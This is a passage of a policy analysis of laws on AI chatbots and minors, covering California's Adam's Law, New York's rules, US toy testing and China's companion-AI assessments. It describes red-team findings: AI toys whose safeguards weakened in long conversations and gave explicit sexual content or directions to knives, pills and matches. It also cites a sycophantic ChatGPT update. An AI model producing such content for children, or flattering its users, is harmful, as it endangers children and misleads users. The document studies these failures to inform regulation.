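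Minors also use the adult version, and OpenAI knows this. Launch reviewers could therefore ask what adults would lose from each protection. Adults would lose almost nothing if ChatGPT kept surveys out of crisis conversations or asked whether someone is in immediate danger, so these protections belong in both versions, where they would also help teenagers who gave a false birth date. Adults do lose something from a ban on violent roleplay, so it is better to apply that ban only to users whom an age check identifies as minors.

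For restrictions of that second kind, the adult version's risk depends partly on how many minors the age check misses. OpenAI reasonably held back erotica while that number was high. It then launched ChatGPT for Teens without publishing the current number or how long the software takes to recognise a teenager who has claimed to be an adult.

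## California's Adam's Law: a required risk assessment before release

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The California law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them in writing before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Large companies must also hire independent auditors. But no official has to approve a launch, and a company can keep its assessment to itself.

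### Who has to comply

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general assistants. The law exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for teaching and those that employers provide only to their staff.

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. It relies first on an age signal that devices will send under another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The operating system collects the user's age at account setup, then sends each app the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult). Websites may not receive this signal. Without it, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, and according to Eichen and Leong, draft regulations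 do not accept self-declared ages as proof. This standard is stricter than the knowledge test in SB 243, which a user could defeat by entering a false birth year. A child using a parent's laptop could still pass as an adult.

An operator that bars minors, as Character.AI did, must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. It does not have to do a risk assessment, even though some minors will get past its checks.

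The wording is less clear about an operator that treats every user as a minor. The duty to assess applies to operators that allow child users "once age has been determined", and this operator may never determine anyone's age. A court would probably reject the argument that the operator is therefore exempt from the assessment, but the legislature could have avoided the doubt with clearer wording.

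### What an operator must do before release

The risk assessment must address four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

For each harm, the operator summarises its evaluation results and describes its method. It cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describes any other tests, and identifies any outside experts who helped it develop new ones. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" every risk to children it has identified.

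Suppose an operator is preparing a companion chatbot with long-term memory for 14-year-olds. The operator might run the SAFE-Teen benchmark, find that the chatbot misses half of the indirect signs of suicide risk, and record this under physical harm in its risk assessment. It could then add separate detection software, rerun the benchmark and record the new result. Because SAFE-Teen stops after 20 exchanges, the operator would also need its own test of whether the chatbot encourages dependence over several weeks, or a reason for not running one.

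California requires the assessment to include test results, which British law did not require in Snap's impact assessment. The assessment must also cover the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", so results for the underlying model alone would be incomplete. The operator must complete it before any Californian user gets the chatbot, and so cannot begin a staged rollout there and assess the risks later. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have needed an assessment too, since it materially changed how ChatGPT behaved.

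The law is much weaker on the quality of the tests. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of conversations, and does not require prompts in a minor's voice or separate results for each age group. It requires the results of "any evaluation", which an operator might read as covering only the tests it chose to run. That reading is strained, because the law also requires operators to justify using only public benchmarks, which implies that they have tested something. Even so, an operator could run only KORA's 104 conversations, explain briefly why it did nothing else, and argue that it had complied, although 104 conversations are too few to show that an app is safe.

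"Reasonably mitigate" is also hard to apply. An operator that launched a product with the 66.8% failure rate in Meta's 2025 red-team study would struggle to call its measures reasonable. At a 2% failure rate, whether the measures were reasonable would depend on how serious the failures were and what else the operator could have done.

Chatbots released before July 2027 need no assessment until the operator substantially modifies them. Most large chatbots will probably need one within months because companies update them so often. A company could still avoid the assessment before release by moving a launch up to June.

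The enacted law ties assessments to releases and does not require operators to publish them. They must instead publish a child safety policy that describes their safeguards in general terms. Some accounts describe the law differently. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), for instance, says that California requires operators to conduct and publish annual assessments.

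### Safeguards that do not depend on the assessment

Adam's Law also requires operators to switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default for minors, with a limited exception on memory for those aged 16 and 17. Operators must also limit minors' use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

The operator must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including simulated romance, claims to have feelings, disproportionate flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A romantic persona that remembers a 14-year-old's quarrel and messages her at eleven at night would conflict with three rules, on romance, memory and notifications. If a parent had changed the memory and notification settings, the persona would still conflict with the rule against romance.

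If the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after it notifies a parent or learns that the conversations caused a child's death or serious injury.

The change from the old rules to the new ones leaves a six-month gap. The amendment that removes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them start on 1 July. Between those dates, California's chatbot law will not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit output. The suicide and self-harm protocol, which covers users of every age, will continue.

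### Which audit rules apply

SB 1119 contains two versions of section 21814, on independent audits. The first applies only if AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, failed to become law. The second applies if AB 1405 became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. *AB 1405* (2026), a legislative record from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, shows that the bill became Chapter 178 on 9 September 2026. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the second version applies. AB 1405's main duties start in 2029, but the condition depends only on when the law takes effect.

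The timetable is the same in both versions. An operator needs its first audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases the chatbot, whichever is later, and another every two years. After the first audit, it also needs one before releasing any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

The two versions regulate auditors differently. The first sets its own independence standards and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second relies on AB 1405, which requires auditors to register and forbids them to audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. AB 1405 requires a signed statement but no certification under penalty of perjury. The official summary of SB 1119 still mentions perjury, but that requirement is only in the first version, which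 does not apply.

Registration begins on 1 January 2029, the same day as the deadline for the first audits. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 can therefore use an auditor whom AB 1405's detailed rules do not yet cover. The first audits of the most widely used chatbots may thus take place under weaker rules than later ones. SB 1119 itself still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but it does not define independence.

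Auditors examine whether the operator has established the required policies and followed them. They must describe the measures the operator took against each risk and document how it tested them, but they do not have to test the chatbot themselves. An auditor could accurately report that an operator had followed its procedures even though the chatbot gave dangerous answers that the operator's tests had missed.

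The company keeps the full report. It must send the state Attorney General a summary within 30 business days, with an officer's attestation that the summary is accurate. It must also post its own, more general summary online within 90 days, which is all that parents will see of the auditor's findings. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and personal privacy, and can use it in enforcement but must keep it confidential.

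Until 2032, an operator is exempt from the audit rules if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million, but it must still carry out risk assessments.

### A large company and a start-up

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion and a start-up with $20 million each launch a companion chatbot for teenagers in September 2027. In June 2029 both release an update that is riskier according to their assessments, and in March 2030 both launch a second, quite different chatbot.

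| Date | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027: first launch | Risk assessment before release; no audit yet | Risk assessment before release |
| 1 January 2029: audit deadline | First audit complete | No audit |
| June 2029: riskier update | New assessment and an audit before release | New assessment |
| March 2030: second chatbot | Assessment and an audit before release | Assessment |
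| January 2031 | Next regular audit of the first chatbot, if the first audit finished at the deadline | No audit |
| From 1 January 2032 | Audits continue | Audit rules apply |

Teenagers could use the large company's first chatbot for more than 15 months before any required outside examination, and the start-up's for more than four years. The large company could have released its riskier update without an audit if it had made the update in 2028, before its first audit. The law sets no new deadline for companies whose exemption ends in 2032, so the start-up would be wise to complete an audit by then.

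Revenue is a poor measure of how many children a product could hurt. Character.AI had millions of accounts registered to minors, but its app sold for less than $25 million in cash. Character Technologies would almost certainly have been exempt from audits. A threshold based on the number of minors using a chatbot would match the risk better, though it would cost some small companies more.

The rule about riskier updates also gives companies a reason to underrate risk. If an audit takes two months, a team can launch two months sooner by recording no increase in risk. The next regular audit may show that the rating was too low, but by then children could have used the update for almost two years. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring an audit for certain changes, such as longer memory, whatever rating the company gives them.

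### Penalties and the right to sue

The Attorney General and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be:

- 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million if the company was negligent
- 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million if it acted intentionally

The smaller sum is two and a half times the start-up's annual revenue, while the larger is less than a month's revenue for the $2 billion company. A second violation affecting the same children could double either sum.

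Courts may award much less, partly because the law does not define an "affected" child. If an operator negligently skipped its assessment, a prosecutor could argue that the omission affected all 10,000 users. The operator could reply that it affected only those the chatbot harmed. If there were 50, the maximum would fall from $50 million to $250,000.

A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices or measures against prohibited behaviour. The child can recover actual damages, but not the $1,000 per violation that SB 243 offers as an alternative, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. This right to sue does not cover a missing risk assessment or audit.

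There is a reasonable case for that limit. Chatbots hurt children through their responses and actions, and a right to sue over missing documents could produce many claims with little connection to an injury. SB 1119 also preserves remedies under other laws, so a family might still use a missing assessment as evidence of carelessness in a product liability case. But the limit means only prosecutors can enforce the main duty that applies before anyone is hurt, and they do not receive the assessments.

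The threat of a penalty may be weak for a small operator. Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets thinks there is a 1% chance that prosecutors will discover it deliberately skipped an assessment. The maximum penalty for 10,000 children would be $150 million, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its expected loss is at most $100,000. Thorough testing could cost more than that. Requiring every operator to file its assessment with the Attorney General at launch would make a missing assessment obvious without delaying launches for approval.

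The Attorney General can also seek a court order against an operator, which could require it to take an unassessed chatbot off the market. This will usually happen after release, because the law does not require companies to notify the state of launches.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). Early versions required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after industry objections, according to the trade association TechNet's comments to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

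A companion bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm. According to the Assembly Committee, Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether. His concern was reasonable, because no test can prove that a chatbot is incapable of these behaviours. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

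While legislators were still working on a bill, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure covering age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. In March 2026 a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups published an open letter opposing OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the advocacy group Children Now said the measure had loopholes and was hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI stopped pursuing the measure.

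Legislators then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on 30 August. SB 1119 passed the next day, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

Legislators weakened the assessment as they amended the bill. The draft that the Assembly Committee analysed in July required operators to estimate the likelihood of each harm, compare the risks for different age groups and use data from real conversations. Legislators removed all of these requirements, along with provisions for punitive damages, researchers' access to audit data and an annual public report by the Attorney General.

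Successive drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also added and then removed a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm. This was probably the most important provision lost. Under it, a prosecutor could have argued that a chatbot was too dangerous to offer even if the operator had assessed it carefully. Under the enacted law, the test is whether the operator took reasonable measures.

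### Objections on cost, privacy and access

Business groups objected most strongly to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that similar European rules had led to a "continuous loop of auditing", and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said annual assessments and audits would burden small companies disproportionately. The final law addresses much of this criticism. It does not require annual assessments, spaces regular audits two years apart, exempts smaller companies from these audits until 2032, and lets one assessment cover several comparable chatbots.

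TechNet also argued that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than good internal evaluation. There is little evidence either way for chatbots. But internal evaluation often leaves the public with nothing to check, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) identified the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing as an obstacle to learning about the risks. Adam's Law will only partly remove that obstacle, because most of the results will stay private.

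The Chamber's coalition wanted the risk assessments kept private, warning that publication could make staff less candid and invite lawsuits. That concern is legitimate for internal arguments about whether to launch, but weaker for test results. Companies could publish their failure rates and methods while keeping those arguments confidential.

The coalition also said that psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much. A reply that would not bother a 17-year-old could frighten a 9-year-old. Operators can partly solve this by separately assessing each age band in the device signal, although the law does not require them to.

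On privacy, the device signal resembles the child flag that Ambrose prefers to universal age checks, and it gives the chatbot company little extra information. Privacy is harder to protect on websites, because an operator might ask adults for a face scan or an identity document. The law lets an operator give everyone the minors' protections and lift the time limits only for those it knows are adults. People who use a chatbot briefly would then not have to prove their age, but an adult who wanted more than two hours a day still would.

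TechNet's objection about access is harder to answer. A 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork could reach the two-hour limit on an ordinary evening. A parent can raise the limit, but not every teenager has a parent willing to link an account. Ambrose adds that vague definitions of harm can lead companies to withhold useful information about mental health. Adam's Law expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But it also bans encouraging emotional reliance, and an operator might respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss feelings.

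Some companies may decide that excluding minors is cheaper than complying, because they would avoid the assessments, the audits and most of the lawsuits that the law allows. If many did so, Adam's Law would come close to the result Newsom wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064.

The American Innovators Network also argued that a draft ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague and might violate the First Amendment, and legislators replaced it with the narrower rule about flattery. The risk assessment could face a First Amendment challenge too. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept part of another California law on hold because that part probably compelled speech by making online services report on the risk that children would see harmful material. California could reply that Adam's Law concerns the behaviour of a company's own product and does not require the company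 to publish the assessment. No court has yet decided whether that difference is enough to make the requirement constitutional.

Children's advocates wanted stricter rules. A teachers' union asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted language from a New York bill. The final text forbids romance, claims of emotion and claims of a special relationship with the child, but allows a friendly persona. A complete ban on simulated friendship would be hard to apply to a tutoring chatbot that praises a pupil warmly, although even a friendly chatbot that avoids romance can make a lonely child dependent on it.

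### New York, lobbying and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill on 28 October 2026, saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The law prohibits 12 kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18, such as pretending to be human, building emotional dependence and encouraging self-harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before California's main duties.

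*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) explains that companies must offer several methods of age assurance, including one that does not use government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. Xinhua reports that the Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 and that the state will run a website for complaints. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that a court could order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data.

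New York's approach gives companies a clearer list of what to avoid, but it does not appear to require a risk assessment or an audit before release, so it could miss a harm that legislators did not list. California's assessment could catch such a harm if the operator looked for it. The two approaches work well together because a prohibition gives testers something definite to measure and an assessment requires a company to record what it measured.

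McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products from such laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in several states. Hawaii's would apply some duties only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's only if the minor held an account. Some safety advocates call these conditions loopholes, because a company could suspect that a user was 14 without those duties applying. Adam's Law largely avoids this problem by requiring operators to determine users' ages.

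The KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety bills, passed the U.S. House in June 2026, according to Ambrose. It includes the SAFE BOTs Act, which would regulate how chatbots interact with minors. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, contrasts this with the GUARD Act, which would require every user of an AI companion to verify their age. A third bill, the CHATBOT Act, would make companies build "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026)). The digital rights group EFF objects that stored conversations would attract hackers and that the bill would subject teenagers to rules designed for young children.

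A federal law could also override state ones. Supporters of a single national standard worry about rules that differ from state to state, and Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. StateScoop reports that Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill after widespread opposition from the states. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that overriding the states with a "mediocre or weak" federal law would be a "nonstarter" for children's advocates.

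A federal law's effect on Adam's Law would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only state rules that conflict with federal ones, the risk assessment requirement would probably survive, because a company could follow a federal rule about conversations and still assess its product before release. If Congress overrode every state law on children's use of chatbots, the requirement would end unless the federal law included its own.

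## Toys in the United States and companion AI in China: outside checks before sale or launch

Adam's Law lets a company assess its own chatbot and keep the assessment private. By contrast, a toy must pass tests at an accepted laboratory before it is sold in the United States, and a Chinese provider of companion chatbots must send a safety assessment to a government office before launch. The American laboratories test a toy's materials and construction but not its conversation. The Chinese rules cover conversation and let the state decide which subjects are unacceptable.

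### The tests behind a toy's certificate

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 covers toys intended mainly for children aged 12 or under. Before selling one, the manufacturer or importer must send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal product-safety regulator, has accepted for the relevant tests. A manufacturer may use a laboratory it owns only if the CPSC is satisfied that managers cannot influence the results.

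Many of the tests have numerical limits. A toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead and no more than 0.1% of any of eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). Other tests cover small parts, sharp edges, strong magnets and materials that burn easily.

If the samples pass, the manufacturer or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate. It lists the laboratory, the dates and places of manufacture and testing, and the safety rules that apply to the toy. No official has to approve the certificate before the toy goes on sale, but the CPSC can demand to see it. The company must repeat the tests after a material change (one that could affect whether the toy still complies), and usually at least once a year even without one.

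After sale, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must also tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Chatbot companies have no comparable federal duty to report internal findings about risks to minors.

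The system doesn't keep all unsafe toys from consumers. In the first half of 2025, the CPSC issued 498 violation notices for toys, 65 of them for too much lead. In nearly a quarter of the 498 cases, some of the toys may already have reached the market. Almost all recalls are voluntary, and Murray and colleagues bought toys that companies had already recalled.

The larger problem for a toy with a chatbot inside is that no laboratory has to test what the chatbot says. A teddy bear can hold a valid certificate and still explain to a 5-year-old how to light a match. These instructions might trigger the 24-hour reporting duty, because a child could get burned. A sexual conversation probably would not, since the law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

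### The FoloToy bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that publishes *Trouble in Toyland*, added AI toys to its annual tests in 2025. It bought four, but one could not hold an internet connection. That left three: Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot. Researchers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

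The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They raised sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They also told each toy that they were leaving, to see whether it would try to keep them. Finally, they checked each toy's privacy features and parental controls.

Early in the conversations, all three toys tended to dodge these subjects or send the user to an adult. In longer conversations, Kumma, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual subjects the researchers hadn't mentioned. The rocket's safeguards continued to work. Miko 3 usually retained nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also prevented the long conversations in which its safeguards could have weakened.

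Kumma also told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Owners could choose a different AI model on a website, and when the researchers picked one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to strike a match. A laboratory that tested only the default model would have missed that answer.

Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the words their testers used, and they published examples but no failure rate. The test therefore did not show how often the bear would fail with a real child, but it showed that the bear could fail badly, which was enough to justify taking it off the market.

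After the report came out on 13 November 2025, FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit of all its products. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy described the audit as a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. The company does not appear to have published any results.

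Accounts differ on which model the returning bear used. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website, but OpenAI did not confirm that it had restored access. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the website listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. If the bear did move to Coze, OpenAI's suspension led FoloToy to change suppliers but did not keep the bear from children.

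A model supplier can act faster than any regulator because it can switch off a product without a hearing or a court order. But before the report, OpenAI had left most of the checking to its customers. It told the researchers that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let companies build them into toys for children as young as 3, provided the companies kept minors safe. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, researchers in a later investigation by the same group built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes, and major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A supplier could ask every new customer whether children will use the product and require test results from those who answer yes.

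### A second year of tests, and the retailers' response

PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026. One of them, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two others, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, had also failed in 2025, and the company had promised a detailed review. A toy from Ropet took photographs of a researcher in a mode that Ropet says prevents this.

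NBC News ran its own tests that month. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a plush cat sold for 3-year-olds described massacres and sexual violence in detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores.

On 23 November more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that brands selling AI toys on Amazon now need the company's advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart says it blocks children's AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from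 its store*, compares Amazon's new screening to what it might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

Amazon is operating a private approval system for toys, and a brand that fails loses access to a very large retailer. But Fairplay says it is unclear how the approval will work, so parents cannot tell what checks an approved toy has passed. The removals also included Miko's products, even though, according to Miko, PIRG had credited the company with the most consistent safeguards. The policy applies only to Amazon, and Fairplay said that eBay had not taken similar action.

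### California's pause on chatbot toys

From 1 January 2027, nobody in California may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot, a ban enacted before any test of conversation existed. Governor Newsom signed the bill, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB867* records an Assembly vote of 74 to 1. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16, whereas an earlier draft covered everyone under 18. People injured by a violation can sue, as they can under SB 243.

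New York followed on 24 November with a five-year pause on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Both laws take effect after the 2026 Christmas season, so the retailers' decisions matter more for that season.

SB 867 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so its ban covers a toy only if it can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The maker of a robot that retains nothing from one question to the next could argue that its product is still legal. The ban does not cover a companion app on a tablet, even if it can hold the same conversation with a child, because the app is not a physical toy.

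The pause is meant to allow time for safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, but the enacted text does not require any agency to write them. The ban expires on 1 January 2031. Unless someone drafts a standard before then, the toys could return with no more testing than they get now.

Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, objects that researchers know very little about how children use these toys and that a ban will keep it that way. This objection has some force because SB 867 forbids making such toys and has no exception for research, though researchers could still study toys that families already own or work in other states. Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works better than a ban, citing FoloToy's response to the 2025 report. The 2026 tests support this for Kumma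 but not for the Alilo bunny, whose maker did not fix the toy despite similar publicity.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) calls the ban overly broad and says it would deny children potentially beneficial technology. This objection is weaker against a pause on toys than it would be against a ban on general assistants, because a child without an AI toy can still get help with reading or arithmetic elsewhere. Many parents also don't want the companionship. In a Common Sense Media poll (2026), 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly did not.

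### China's safety assessment

China published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. They apply to products that simulate human personality and emotion, such as AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July.

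Before launching a companion AI service in China, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to its provincial cyberspace office. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. These thresholds are based on how many people a fault could affect, unlike the revenue threshold for audits in Adam's Law. The December draft also required a new assessment when a provider added human-like features or when new technology substantially changed the service.

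In China, as in California, the provider does the assessment itself, but a Chinese provider must also submit a report to a government office. It doesn't have to wait for permission to launch, though it would be unwise to launch over that office's objections. Some services may also need outside review, because separate rules issued in March 2026 require experts to review certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins.

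The December draft required providers to give minors a special mode with reminders and time limits, and to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering them emotional companionship. Guardians would receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use and be able to block particular characters. Providers would also have to identify users who are probably minors, move them into the special mode and offer a way to appeal. The regulators revised the draft before adopting it, so the final duties may differ in detail. If the regulators kept the consent rule, it is stricter than ChatGPT for Teens, which a teenager can still use after refusing to link their account to a parent's.

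There is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes Chinese AI enforcement as significantly more intense in late 2025, before these rules existed. No penalty under the rules appears to have become public in their first four and a half months.

### Who decides what a chatbot may say

The Chinese rules are partly meant to protect users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the rules' official aims also include safeguarding national security. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the draft's list of banned content included material that endangers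 national security or involves illegal religious activities, alongside obscenity, gambling and violence.

An office that can delay a chatbot's launch over its answers about self-harm can use the same power over its answers about the government. A company that cannot risk a delay will tend to block borderline answers. A lonely teenager who belongs to a banned religious group might then find that the chatbot will not discuss the main thing on his mind.

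A democratic country could drift towards a milder version of this. PIRG's researchers asked the toys whether God was real and whether the events in the Bible happened, because some parents would rather answer such questions themselves. The toys' answers are useful to shoppers, but if a government laboratory used the same questions to decide which toys could be sold, it would be ruling on what a toy may say about God.

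Lawmakers can limit the danger by writing a short, closed list of harms into the law, such as encouraging self-harm, sexual conversation with a child and instructions for dangerous acts. The regulator should not be able to add to the list on its own, and companies should be able to appeal its decisions in court. Publishing the categories and the pass marks would let outsiders see whether political subjects had been added, even if the test prompts stayed private.

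### Retesting a product that changes every month

Pendley (2026) writes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, "The bear you buy in November may change by February." A certificate for lead remains informative because the plastic does not change after the toy leaves the factory, but a chatbot runs on a server, where the operator or its model supplier can replace it overnight.

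Toy law's rule on material changes offers a starting point, but allowing partial testing, as that rule does, would be risky for chatbots. A toy maker that changes only the paint can often test only the paint. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so a laboratory would have to test the whole product after any important change, though not after every change.

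| Change | Outside check before release |
|---|---|
| A new model or model supplier, or a lower minimum age | Full test of the finished product |
| Longer memory, or personas meant for friendship or romance | Full test, with conversations spread over several days |
| New instructions or filters | Automated rerun of a private set of prompts, within a day |
| A return to the last approved version | None; the operator reports it afterwards |

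Without the last row, an approval rule could keep a dangerous version in use. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, and a company in that position should not have to wait for an examiner first. A company could also launch an urgent new filter immediately and do the rerun afterward.

The delay would depend mainly on the length of the conversations. To be 95% confident that a toy gives a prohibited reply in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 independent conversations without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of talk. Testing ten copies of the toy at once, day and night, with synthetic speech would take about two days. With hour-long conversations, which are closer to those in which Kumma did worst, it would take twelve and a half days.

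For a chatbot with monthly updates, testing each update for two weeks would add up to 168 days of waiting a year. If only two of the twelve updates needed the full test and the others needed a one-day rerun, the total would fall to 38 days. Users would keep the approved version in the meantime, so waiting would delay improvements but not leave them without the product. The test would still miss slow harms such as dependence.

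It is harder to say who would do the testing. Toy laboratories know how to handle samples and keep records that a regulator can trust, but they measure lead against a fixed limit, and no agreed limit exists for conversation. Murray and colleagues found that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so two competent laboratories could disagree about the same toy. The groups that have built tests of how chatbots treat minors have more relevant skills, but there are few of them, and the CPSC has not accepted any of them for this work. A regulator would have to write a standard and then accredit testers against it, which could easily take two or three years. California's pause is long enough for that if the work starts soon.

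Under toy law, the seller also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign laboratories at random and have them buy the toy from a shop, as PIRG did, instead of accepting a sample the maker prepared.

Outside approval makes the most sense for toys. Adults lose nothing if a toy's release is delayed, and a toy for 5-year-olds needs to discuss far fewer subjects than a general assistant. Its maker can also keep the same version of a model for months and remove the option to choose another, so that the toy sold is the same as the one tested. An hour of conversation with Kumma before it went on sale could have exposed the fault that PIRG found afterwards.

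The case for requiring an outside check before launch is weaker for a general assistant that a 15-year-old shares with millions of adults. A delay affects all of them, users can ask about almost any subject, and an official with power over the product has power over what much of the public can ask. A better rule for such assistants would combine China's filing duty with the 24-hour report from U.S. toy law. The operator would send its test results to a regulator at launch and after each major change, and would report any serious hazard to minors within a day of learning of it. The regulator could order an outside test if the results or reports justified one.

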